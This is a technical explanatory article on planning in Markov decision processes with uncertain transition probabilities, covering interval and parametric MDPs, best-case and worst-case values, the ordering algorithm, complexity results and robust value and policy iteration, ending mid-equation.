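# Best-case and worst-case planning when transition probabilities are uncertain

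## Two questions about a controller whose model is uncertain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system whose behavior depends partly on someone's step-by-step decisions and partly on chance. Operations researchers began using such models in the late 1940s and the 1950s, typically to manage inventories over time (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Today MDPs also appear in formal verification, where engineers check that a system meets its specification, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error.

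An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, the system moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. An MDP also has an objective, given either by rewards that the controller collects along the way or by a set of goal states.

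A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, the choice may be random and may depend on the whole history of states and actions. A stationary deterministic policy is simpler because it always takes the same action in the same state. Simplicity matters in practice. Grand-Clément remarks that a randomised policy may be hard to explain to practitioners when the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. When the probabilities are known exactly, some stationary deterministic policy does as well as any other policy for each of the two objectives below, but this is not always true when the probabilities are uncertain.

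Once the policy and the probabilities are fixed, the run of the system is a random sequence, and the policy's value is its average score over such runs. For discounted reward the value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10; the closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the distant future counts. The other common objective is the probability of ever reaching a goal state, with no discounting. Under a stationary policy, both kinds of value obey a recursion from one step to the next. The discounted value of a state is the expected reward there plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The goal probability is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it is simply the average of the goal probabilities of the next states.

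Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) work through a case of the second kind in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the verification program Storm. Their example is the children's board game First Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Each roll of a six-sided die shows one of the four fruits, moves the raven a step closer, or shows a basket. The players have a choice only when they roll the basket, which lets them pick any fruit. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the players win with probability 0.6314 under the best policy.

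### From one model to a set of models

The figure of 0.6314 assumes a fair die, but most transition probabilities come from less reliable sources. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that reinforcement learning has to estimate them from data. In verification, the full model is often too large to build, so analysts use sampling there too, and any sample can be misleading. Grand-Clément objects to planning as if the estimates were exact, because values depend on the probabilities in a rather complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimates may do badly under probabilities quite close to them.

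The alternative is to plan for many models at once. A model here is one full assignment of transition probabilities, which defines one exact MDP. The uncertainty set contains every model the planner considers possible. For example, if the estimates come from counts of past transitions, the planner might include every model whose probabilities lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the estimates, with a smaller $\epsilon$ for transitions that have more observations. An MDP with an uncertainty set, planned for its worst model, is called a robust MDP.

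Much of the work on best and worst cases uses one particular kind of set. In an interval MDP, or bounded-parameter MDP, each transition probability has a lower bound $l(s,a,s')$ and an upper bound $u(s,a,s')$. A model belongs to the set if all its probabilities respect their bounds and, for each state and action, sum to 1. Such a model exists only if the bounds satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} l(s,a,s')\;\le\;1\;\le\;\sum_{s'} u(s,a,s')\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

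If the lower bounds summed to 1.1, any probabilities within the bounds would total more than 1, and if the upper bounds summed to 0.9, they would total less than 1. When the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, setting every probability to its lower bound and then raising them one at a time, each no further than its upper bound, until the total is 1 gives a valid distribution.

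Volk and colleagues turn their board game into an interval MDP by widening the probability of each face of the die from 1/6 to the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The lower bounds then sum to 30/36 and the upper bounds to 42/36, so the condition holds. The six probabilities must still sum to 1, so they cannot all be 7/36, and any probability added to the raven must come off the fruit or the basket. An interval MDP has no such constraint across different states and actions so, oddly, the die may be loaded one way while the trees are full and another way when they are nearly bare.

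### The best-case value and the worst-case value

Tewari and Bartlett (2007) write in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes with Average Reward Criterion* that the meaning of "optimal policy", which is clear for a single MDP, is "not entirely straightforward" for a set of them. A policy has a value in each model, and the policy that does best in one model may do poorly in another. A planner also cannot solve the models one by one, because an interval MDP generally contains uncountably many.

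Two numbers summarise what the controller can achieve. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the uncertainty set and $V_M(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in model $M$, from a given starting state. Then

$$\text{best-case value}\;=\;\sup_{\pi}\,\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi),\qquad\quad \text{worst-case value}\;=\;\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi).$$

The supremum (sup) is the maximum, or the limit that values approach when no maximum exists, and the infimum (inf) is the equivalent for the minimum. Each formula uses a single model for the whole run. The gap is the best-case value minus the worst-case value.

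Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský (2019), in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give a practical interpretation of each formula. They describe the best-case problem as a "design challenge", in which the designer chooses the transition probabilities within the bounds and builds the system and its controller together to make the goal as likely as possible. The worst-case problem arises when a planner does not know the real world exactly or has only imprecise measurements of it, and wants a safe policy that performs reasonably under any concrete model the intervals allow.

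The two readings differ in who chooses the model. In the best case the planner picks both the policy and the model, so the order of the two suprema is irrelevant and the best-case value is the highest optimal value of any model in the set. In the worst case the planner has to commit to a policy first. Grand-Clément describes this as a zero-sum game against an adversary, often called nature, who picks the model that does the most harm. In verification research, Volk and colleagues call the best-case resolution of the uncertainty cooperative or angelic, and the worst-case resolution robust or demonic.

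In the board game, the players' probability of winning is 0.7961 under the cooperative reading and 0.4315 under the robust reading. Changing the probability of each face of the die by at most 1/36 is enough to turn a game the players should usually win into one they will lose more often than not. Volk and colleagues judge that the die matters far more here than the players' strategy, which is unsurprising because the players have a choice only when the die shows the basket.

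A robust policy is one that attains the worst-case value. An optimistic policy is one that, paired with some model in the uncertainty set, attains the best-case value. The formulas contain suprema rather than maxima, so it is not obvious that such policies exist. Grand-Clément proves that with discounted rewards a robust policy exists for every uncertainty set, though for some sets it has to depend on the history. If the set is also closed (it contains its own boundary, as an interval MDP does), then every policy has a worst model within the set.

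### Two actions, one of them uncertain

The smallest example that separates the two values has a start state, a goal and a dead end. The controller takes one action in the start state, and the run then ends in the goal or the dead end. Action "steady" reaches the goal with probability 0.7. Action "variable" reaches it with some probability $p$ between 0.6 and 0.95, so it fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.4. The lower bounds for "variable" sum to 0.65 and the upper bounds to 1.35, which satisfies the interval MDP requirement that the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

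A designer who can choose $p$ sets it to 0.95 and takes "variable", so the best-case value is 0.95. A designer who must accept any $p$ in the interval is guaranteed 0.7 from "steady" but only 0.6 from "variable", so the worst-case value is 0.7 and the gap is 0.25. Choosing between the actions at random does not raise the worst-case value. If the controller takes "variable" with probability $q$, the guarantee is $0.7(1-q)+0.6q = 0.7-0.1q$, which is highest at $q=0$.

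The optimistic policy chooses "variable", which guarantees only 0.6. This is less than the worst-case value, so a planner who computes the best case and deploys the resulting policy gets a weaker guarantee than was available. How much this matters depends on where the interval comes from. Suppose "variable" is a machine whose reliability depends on a part yet to be bought. Then a buyer can get 0.95 by choosing the right part, and the optimistic policy is the right plan. If the interval instead reflects a short test run of a machine already installed, nobody can choose $p$, and 0.95 is only an upper limit on what the planner can hope for.

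| True value of $p$ | Value of "steady" | Value of "variable" | Optimal value of the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The robust policy also has a drawback. It yields 0.7 in every row, which at $p=0.95$ is 0.25 less than a controller who knew the true model would get.

### Why the true optimum lies between the two values

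In every row of the table the optimal value lies between 0.7 and 0.95. This holds for any uncertainty set that contains the true model, and the proof takes two lines. Let $M_0$ be the true model and $V^*(M_0)=\sup_\pi V_{M_0}(\pi)$ its optimal value. Since $M_0$ belongs to the set, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi)\;\le\;V_{M_0}(\pi)\;\le\;\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi).$$

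Taking the supremum over policies of each of the three terms gives the worst-case value on the left, $V^*(M_0)$ in the middle and the best-case value on the right.

Dean, Givan and Leach (1997) state both bounds for interval MDPs in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*. They add that the robust policy earns at least the lower bound when applied to the true system. The best policy for the true model would earn an amount between the two bounds, but some other policies can earn less than both, as "variable" does at $p=0.6$.

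The best-case and worst-case values are guaranteed to bound the true optimum only if the set contains the true model. If the real $p$ were 0.98, the true optimum would lie above the best-case value. If "steady" succeeded with probability 0.55 and "variable" with 0.6, the true optimum would be 0.6, below the supposed guarantee of 0.7.

The lower bound may also be slack. In an example from Grand-Clément, an unknown parameter is either 0 or 1, and one action leads to the good state when it is 0 and the other when it is 1. If the controller gets a single try, knowing the parameter guarantees success, so both models have an optimal value of 1. Without knowing it, the controller can do no better than toss a fair coin to choose an action, so the worst-case value is 1/2. This gap arises because both actions depend on the same unknown. It cannot occur in an interval MDP, where each action has its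 own bounds. Dean and colleagues show that for these MDPs some model in the set, which they call the pessimistic model, has an optimal value equal to the worst-case value. In the steady/variable example, any model with $p$ at or below 0.7 has this property.

### The early history, 1973 to 2000

Silver's 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, studied uncertain transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to Satia and Lave (1973), whose *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* treated both the best-case and worst-case values, under the names max-max and max-min. For both, they adapted policy iteration, a standard method that improves a policy in rounds.

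Satia and Lave also used the two policies for Bayesian planning, which involves neither a designer nor an adversary. A Bayesian planner puts a probability distribution, the prior, on the possible models and looks for the policy with the highest average value under it. This policy is hard to find, so they searched for it by implicit enumeration, which rules out whole groups of candidates without examining each one. The max-min and max-max policies supplied the lower and upper bounds for the search. The bounds are valid because an average over models always lies between the worst model and the best. In the steady/variable example, a uniform prior over the interval gives $p$ an average of 0.775, so the Bayesian planner takes "variable" and expects 0.775, which lies between 0.7 and 0.95. If the prior's average were below 0.7, the planner would take "steady".

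White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, considered only the max-min question but allowed more general sets, in which finitely many linear inequalities define the possible distributions for each state and action. They thought this form well suited to statistical confidence limits and to statements of likelihood in ordinary language. For example, "a breakdown is at least twice as likely as a delay" becomes an inequality between two probabilities. Separate intervals for the two probabilities could not express this relation.

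Intervals became a subject of their own in May 1997 with a Brown University technical report, *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* by Givan, Leach and Dean. The group needed intervals to lump together similar states of a very large MDP, but presented them as a general model of uncertainty. Their central idea was the interval value function, which gives the range of values a policy can have at each state across the set. "Steady" has the range from 0.7 to 0.7, and "variable" the range from 0.6 to 0.95.

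Choosing a policy then means ranking intervals, and there is more than one sensible way to rank them. In the same year Dean and colleagues wrote of a "pessimistic optimal policy", and the journal version of *Bounded-parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2000) defines optimality by both an optimistic and a pessimistic criterion. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) restates the definitions and gives both rankings. The optimistic ranking compares upper ends and uses lower ends only to break ties, so it puts "variable" first. The pessimistic ranking compares lower ends first, so it prefers "steady". If a third action had the range from 0.5 to 0.95, it would match "variable" in the best case, but the optimistic ranking would still reject it because its lower end is lower.

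Givan, Leach and Dean worked with discounted reward, where the discount factor ensures that the iterative calculations converge. Wu and Koutsoukos extended the method to the probability of reaching a goal, which has no discount factor, and Tewari and Bartlett applied both the best-case and worst-case criteria to long-run average reward.

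## Computing the best-case value

The best-case algorithms that Givan, Leach and Dean developed for interval MDPs rest on the fact that two suprema can change places:

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi)\;=\;\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\,\sup_{\pi} V_M(\pi)\;=\;\sup_{(\pi,M)} V_M(\pi).$$

All three expressions are equal because each is the least upper bound of the values of all pairs of a policy and a model. Swapping a supremum and an infimum, however, can change the value, as in Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, where the controller gains by seeing the model before choosing a policy.

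Since the designer chooses both the policy and the model, the best-case problem for an interval MDP is an MDP with more actions. In state $s$, an action of the larger MDP is a pair $(a,p)$, where $a$ is an original action and $p$ is a distribution over next states that respects the bounds for $s$ and $a$. The next state is then drawn from $p$. A stationary deterministic policy in the larger MDP assigns one such pair to each state. The actions in these pairs form a policy for the original system, and the distributions form the part of the model that this policy uses. For unused actions, the model can have any distributions within the bounds.

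Policies in the larger MDP may pick a different distribution on each visit to the same state, but this freedom does not give the designer a better best-case value than choosing the distributions once. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) reduces the larger MDP to an equivalent one with finitely many actions, and in such an MDP some stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

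### The optimistic Bellman equation

In an MDP with known probabilities, the Bellman equation expresses the optimal value of each state through the optimal values of its successors. For the larger MDP it becomes

$$V(s)\;=\;\max_{a}\;\max_{p\in\Delta(s,a)}\Big\{\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\},$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $\Delta(s,a)$ is the set of distributions within the bounds. The solution $V$ is the best-case value from every starting state. A learner who has no power over the model can use the same equation to decide what to explore, but for the designer the inner maximum is a real choice.

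Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their averages under any one distribution also differ by at most $d$, and so do the largest averages available to the designer. Discounting then reduces the difference to at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the true values lie between 0 and 10, so 66 rounds from a guess of zero bring the error below 0.01.

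For the probability of reaching a goal, the reward term disappears, $\gamma$ becomes 1 and the goal has value 1. The estimates start at 0 everywhere else and rise towards the answer, but a small change between two rounds no longer guarantees that they are close to it. Haddad and Monmege therefore simplify the model first, then run a second sequence downwards from 1. The true value lies between the two sequences, so the user can stop once they are close enough to each other.

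### Why only the corner points matter

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but the designer only needs to check the corners of the region defined by the bounds. For a fixed $V$, the average $\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ is linear in $p$, and a linear function on a region with flat sides attains its maximum at a corner.

For interval bounds, Haddad and Monmege describe the corners exactly: every probability except at most one sits at its lower or upper bound. They give an example with three successors, whose intervals are [0, 1], [0, 1/2] and [1/3, 2/3]. There are three ways to choose the free probability and four ways to set the other two to their bounds, which makes twelve candidates. In seven of them the free probability would have to leave its interval for the total to be 1. The remaining five are the corners:

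$$\left(\tfrac23,0,\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(\tfrac16,\tfrac12,\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23\right).$$

One action with intervals thus becomes five actions with exact probabilities. This proves that a finite MDP is enough, but the method is impractical for computation because an action with $n$ successors has $n\,2^{n-1}$ candidates, or about 10.5 million when $n = 20$.

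### The ordering algorithm

Fortunately, the best corner can be found without listing the others. The procedure, which goes back to Givan, Leach and Dean, has three steps:

1. Sort the successor states by their current value, highest first.
2. Give each successor its lower bound.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability as far as its upper bound allows, until the total is 1.

Suppose an action has three successors with values 10, 6 and 1 and probability intervals [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4]. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, so 0.4 of the probability remains to be distributed.

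| Successor value | Interval | Lower bound | Added | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first successor receives 0.3 of the spare probability, which brings it to its upper bound. The second receives the remaining 0.1, and the third stays at its lower bound. The expected value is $0.5\cdot10+0.4\cdot6+0.1\cdot1=7.5$.

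No other distribution does better, because anyone holding a different one could improve it by moving probability upwards. Take (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which also respects the intervals and has expectation 5.7. Moving 0.2 from the successor worth 1 to the successor worth 10 gains $0.2\cdot 9=1.8$ and gives 7.5. Such a move is possible whenever a better successor is below its upper bound while a worse one is above its lower bound. The algorithm's output leaves no such pair. (The pessimistic version fills the list from the other end.)

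In the First Orchard game with the imprecise die, the lower bounds leave 6/36 of the probability to distribute, and each face can receive at most 2/36 more. In the best case, the three faces that help the players most therefore have probability 7/36 each, and the other three have 5/36 each.

Sorting $n$ successors takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps, and the pass down the list takes at most $n$ more. Because all actions use the same vector $V$, a program can sort the whole state space once per round and reuse the ranking, which is how Dean and colleagues describe their method. The true ranking of the states would determine the best model, but it isn't known in advance. Each round therefore uses the ranking by current estimates to select a model, performs one step of ordinary value iteration on that model, and ranks the states again.

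The method scales to large models. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a software package that runs the algorithm on graphics processors. The third step can treat all successors at the same time, even though the probability left for each depends on what the earlier ones took. The program first computes a running total of the room between the bounds, which gives the amount the earlier successors can absorb. In the example, each successor has room for 0.3, so the amounts still available on reaching them are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

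Mathiesen and colleagues tested 35 models, ranging from a few tens of transitions to tens of millions. On the largest model, 200 rounds took 30 seconds on a graphics processor and 372 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 1,235 seconds for the established verification program PRISM. These runs computed pessimistic values, but the optimistic calculation does the same work with the sorting order reversed, so its timings should be similar.

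### A policy and a model to build

After value iteration converges, one last pass recovers a policy and a model. In each state, the designer records an action that attains the outer maximum, and these actions form an optimistic policy. The ordering algorithm also returns a distribution for every state and action, including actions the policy doesn't use. Together these distributions form a complete model, which Dean and colleagues call the optimistic model. Its optimal value is the highest in the set at every state, so the designer can use the same model for any starting state.

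In the steady/variable example, the lower bounds for "variable" leave 0.35 of the probability to distribute, and the best-case computation assigns all of it to the goal. It returns the policy "take variable" and the instruction to build a machine with $p=0.95$.

### When one parameter governs several transitions

The ordering algorithm treats each state and action separately, as if the designer could set the probabilities for each independently. Real designs seldom allow this. A pump of a given make has the same failure rate wherever the plant uses it, and a biased coin has the same bias on every flip. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, consider the independent choices of interval models unrealistic for this reason.

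A parametric MDP keeps the dependence between transition probabilities. The probabilities are polynomials, or fractions of polynomials, in a set of parameters, and one parameter may appear in many places. Fixing the parameters gives an exact MDP. Junges and colleagues give the example of a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by flipping coins. With fair coins, each number comes up with probability 1/6. If the procedure alternates between two coins that show heads with probabilities 2/5 and 7/10, a two comes up with probability only 1/10. The designer may want to know how unfair the coins can be if a two must come up with probability above 3/20. Each coin's bias affects several steps of the procedure, so the designer has to consider those effects together.

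Randomised controllers are perhaps the clearest case in which someone chooses the probabilities, since a designer can easily set them in software. For example, suppose a robot must turn left in one corridor and right in the next, and a wrong turn ends the run. The corridors look identical and the robot has no memory, so it must turn left with the same probability $x$ in both. It succeeds with probability $x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/4, reached at $x=1/2$. The ordering algorithm would set $x=1$ in the first corridor and $x=0$ in the second, and return a value of 1, which no such robot can achieve. Checking only the corners, $x=0$ and $x=1$, also fails because both give a success probability of 0. As Junges and colleagues point out, this example reflects a general equivalence between choosing parameters in a Markov chain (an MDP with one action per state) and finding a controller with a fixed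 amount of memory for a system whose state it cannot fully observe.

### How hard the coupled problem is

The suprema still commute when transitions share parameters, so the best-case question remains a search over pairs. In the usual yes-or-no form, it is

$$\text{Is there a parameter value } x \text{ and a policy } \pi \text{ such that } \Pr\nolimits_x^{\pi}(\text{reach the goal})\ge \tfrac12\,?$$

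The threshold 1/2 is a convention, since adding a random step at the start can convert any other rational threshold to 1/2. Papers in this area also often study a different question, whether some parameter value works for *every* policy. This question applies when an engineer must choose the parts before handing the system to an unreliable operator, and its answer is generally not the best-case value.

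*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) related both questions to the existential theory of the reals. This is the set of true statements of the form "there exist real numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ such that ...", where the rest combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "there exist $x$ and $y$ with $x^2+y^2=1$ and $xy>1/3$" belongs to the theory, but the same statement with 2/3 in place of 1/3 does not. Deciding whether a statement belongs is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and can be done using an amount of memory polynomial in the statement's length.

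Winkler and colleagues show that the best-case question with the threshold "at least 1/2" is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This means a computer can efficiently translate the question into a statement in this theory, and any such statement into a best-case question. The translation into the theory introduces an unknown value for each state. If a transition has unknown probability $x$, the equation for its state multiplies $x$ by the unknown value of the successor, so the equations are polynomial rather than linear. The choice of an action becomes an "or" between equations.

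The second translation builds a Markov chain whose goal probability is a given polynomial. For $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac13y$, the first step leads with probability 1/2 to a branch where two transitions of probability $x$ must both succeed, with probability 1/3 to a branch with one transition of probability $y$, and otherwise to a dead end. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the construction handles negative terms by replacing $-x$ with $(1-x)-1$, then adding a constant and rescaling. For example, $-2x^2y+y$ becomes the goal probability $(-2x^2y+y+2)/8$. These chains have no cycles and no choice of actions, so the shared parameters alone make the problem hard.

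The general problem is not known to be in NP. The obvious proof of a "yes" answer is a list of parameter values that work, but the only such values may be irrational, so they can't be written as fractions. For example, between 0 and 1, $-(x^2-\tfrac12)^2\ge 0$ holds only at $x=1/\sqrt2$. This obstacle disappears if the goal probability must be strictly above 1/2, because any solution then has rational solutions near it. Junges and colleagues prove that this strict version is NP-hard but leave its exact complexity open.

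The problem is easier when the number of parameters is fixed, however many states the design has. It is then in NP, with a policy that lists one action per state as the certificate. Applying the policy turns the parametric MDP into a parametric Markov chain, which known algorithms can then check in polynomial time. Suilen and colleagues call this case NP-complete in their survey, but Junges and colleagues prove only that it is in NP and say that its precise complexity remains open.

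### Synthesis tools up to 2026

Exact methods compute the goal probability as a function of the parameters. This function can be unwieldy even for a small model, because the best policy changes from one part of the parameter space to another. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, illustrate this with a cloud service that can respond to a fault by repairing the request locally or migrating it to a backup. With parameters $p$ and $q$, the probabilities of recovery are

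$$f_{\text{repair}}=\frac{pq}{1-p^2+p^2q},\qquad f_{\text{migrate}}=\frac{p^2(1-q)}{1-pq+p^2q}.$$

A larger $q$ raises the recovery probability under repair and lowers it under migration. If $p$ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9 and $q$ anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the best design has $p=0.9$ and $q=0.8$ and uses repair, which gives a recovery probability of about 0.86. If $q$ is 0.2 instead, migration is better and gives 0.66. A realistic model may have a great many such policies, each with its own formula.

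Chi and colleagues avoid the formulas by sampling. Their tool, PACPMA, draws many parameter values, computes the optimal policy's value in the exact MDP at each one, and fits a polynomial to these values. It computes the fit with a linear programme, which also returns a margin $\lambda$. With a confidence the user sets in advance, the polynomial is within $\lambda$ of the true best value on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the parameter space. The DIRECT optimiser can then search for the best parameters without derivatives, by repeatedly dividing the space into smaller boxes.

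They ran the optimiser on 2,997 benchmarks, including parametric MDPs and parametric Markov chains. DIRECT solved fewer of them than the group's earlier sampling-based optimiser. Where both succeeded, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values, though most of the differences were within $\lambda$. The guarantee is weak because the excluded fraction $\varepsilon$ could contain the optimum. Chi and colleagues bound the distance from the true optimum only under further assumptions, including a limit on how steeply the value can change. A designer can still solve the exact MDP at whatever parameters the search returns, and the resulting value is certainly achievable, but it remains uncertain how much better another design might be.

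When parameters are shared, the ordering algorithm gives an upper bound on the best-case value rather than the value itself. It ignores the coupling, which gives the designer extra freedom, so the result is never too low. The error shrinks as the range of the parameter shrinks. For the robot in the corridors, the true optimum is 0.25, but the full range from 0 to 1 gives a useless bound of 1. Splitting the range in half and taking the higher of the two results lowers the bound to 0.5. Four pieces give 0.375, and eight give 0.3125. A program can also discard any piece whose bound is lower than a value already achieved elsewhere.

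Parameter lifting, an established synthesis technique, drops the coupling and splits the parameter space in this way. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) concerns finer abstractions for parametric Markov chains. The main obstacle is the number of pieces, since halving the range of each of twenty parameters produces more than a million boxes. For models with thousands of parameters, the tool PROPhESY can instead solve a series of convex approximations for the question about every policy, but the search may end at a local optimum.

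## Computing the worst-case value

The worst-case value is the value of a game between the controller and nature. In each state the controller picks an action, nature picks the distribution that is worst for the controller, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, express this as a stochastic game with an extra state for every state-action pair, where nature chooses a distribution from the uncertainty set. In an interval MDP, the corner distributions again suffice, so the game is finite, and nature gains nothing by changing its choice between visits. The game therefore has the same value as the sup-inf formula with a single model.

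### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), laid the foundations for solving this game by dynamic programming. Their central equation is

$$V(s)\;=\;\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\Delta(s,a)}\Big\{\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

It differs from the optimistic equation only in the inner minimum, so the proof that value iteration converges needs only one new step. Take two guesses $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a given state and action, let $p$ be the worst distribution for $W$. Then

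$$\min_{q}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')W(s')+d\;=\;\min_{q}\sum_{s'}q(s')W(s')+d.$$

The same argument with $V$ and $W$ exchanged gives the opposite bound, so the two minima differ by at most $d$. As in the best case, discounting multiplies this bound by $\gamma$, and taking the maximum over actions does not increase it. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore a contraction. Each round of robust value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the unique solution.

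The contraction also gives a stopping rule. If a round changes no estimate by more than $\varepsilon$, the new estimates are within $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the solution. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound is 0.009.

The solution $V$ is the worst-case value, the most that any policy can guarantee across the models in the set. Let $\pi$ be the policy that takes a maximising action in each state, and let $M^*$ be the model formed by the minimising distributions. In any model of the set, one step under $\pi$ followed by a reward of $V$ is worth at least $V$. Repeating this argument at each step shows that $\pi$ earns at least $V$ in every model. In $M^*$, one step under any action followed by a reward of $V$ is worth at most $V$, so no policy earns more than $V$ there, even if its actions depend on the whole history. $M^*$ is the pessimistic model of Dean and colleagues.

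### The ordering algorithm in reverse

When transition probabilities are given as intervals, the ordering algorithm finds the minimum expected value if it assigns the spare probability to the lowest-valued states first. The table uses the same intervals as before and the same values of 10, 6 and 1.

| Successor value | Interval | Lower bound | Added | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
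| 6 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the original order the distribution is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and its expectation is $2+2.4+0.4=4.8$. The designer obtained 7.5 from the same intervals.

Similar shortcuts exist for sets of other shapes. An $L_1$ ball contains every distribution reachable from a central estimate by moving at most $\sigma$ of probability. In the worst case, nature moves all of $\sigma$ from the best successors to the worst one. If the estimate is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and $\sigma=0.3$, the result is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), and the expectation falls from 6.6 to 3.9. If linear inequalities describe the set, each minimum is a small linear programme. Meggendorfer and colleagues also treat balls in other norms, such as the Euclidean norm, where the worst distribution lies on a curved surface.

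### Robust policy iteration

Value iteration approaches the answer without, in general, reaching it. Robust policy iteration, which also goes back to Iyengar, can reach it exactly. It starts from any stationary deterministic policy and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the policy's value in its own worst model.
2. Using these values, compute the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation for each action separately.
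3. Switch every state to its best action, or stop if no switch is an improvement.

Consider a machine that is either working or broken, with $\gamma=0.9$. A broken machine earns nothing and is working again the next day with probability 1/2. A working machine earns 1 a day if the owner runs it at full speed, and 0.9 if the owner also services it. The probability that it is still working the next day is between 0.7 and 0.9 at full speed, and between 0.9 and 0.95 with servicing.

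Suppose the first policy is full speed. In its worst model, the probability is 0.7 and the value from the working state is 6.71. Servicing for one day and then continuing with these values gives 6.83, so the policy switches to servicing. The value of servicing in its own worst model is 7.73. One day at full speed would now give only 7.58, so the procedure stops. In the best case, full speed is better than servicing. With probability 0.9, the machine is worth 8.59 at full speed, compared with at most 8.32 under servicing. An owner who followed the optimistic policy would have a guaranteed value about 1.03 lower.

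Step 1 was trivial here, but in general it is also an optimisation problem. With the policy held fixed, nature's problem is itself an MDP, in which the actions are distributions and the aim is to minimise the policy's value. This MDP can also be solved by policy iteration, so one policy iteration runs inside another.

### What rectangularity buys

The proof that $V$ is the worst-case value built $M^*$ from separate minimisations, one for each state and action. This works only if $M^*$ belongs to the uncertainty set, so the set must be sa-rectangular, meaning that nature can choose each distribution independently of the others. Interval MDPs have this property by definition. With sa-rectangularity, the planner gets a robust policy that is stationary, deterministic and optimal from every starting state.

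An s-rectangular set allows nature to choose independently for different states, but may tie together the actions within a state. Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, with its guarantee of 1/2, is of this kind. Giving each action a parameter of its own would make the set sa-rectangular and reduce the guarantee to 0. So s-rectangular sets can be less pessimistic, at the price of a randomised policy. The Bellman equation changes accordingly:

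$$V(s)\;=\;\max_{d}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_s}\;\sum_a d(a)\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(a,s')\,V(s')\Big\},$$

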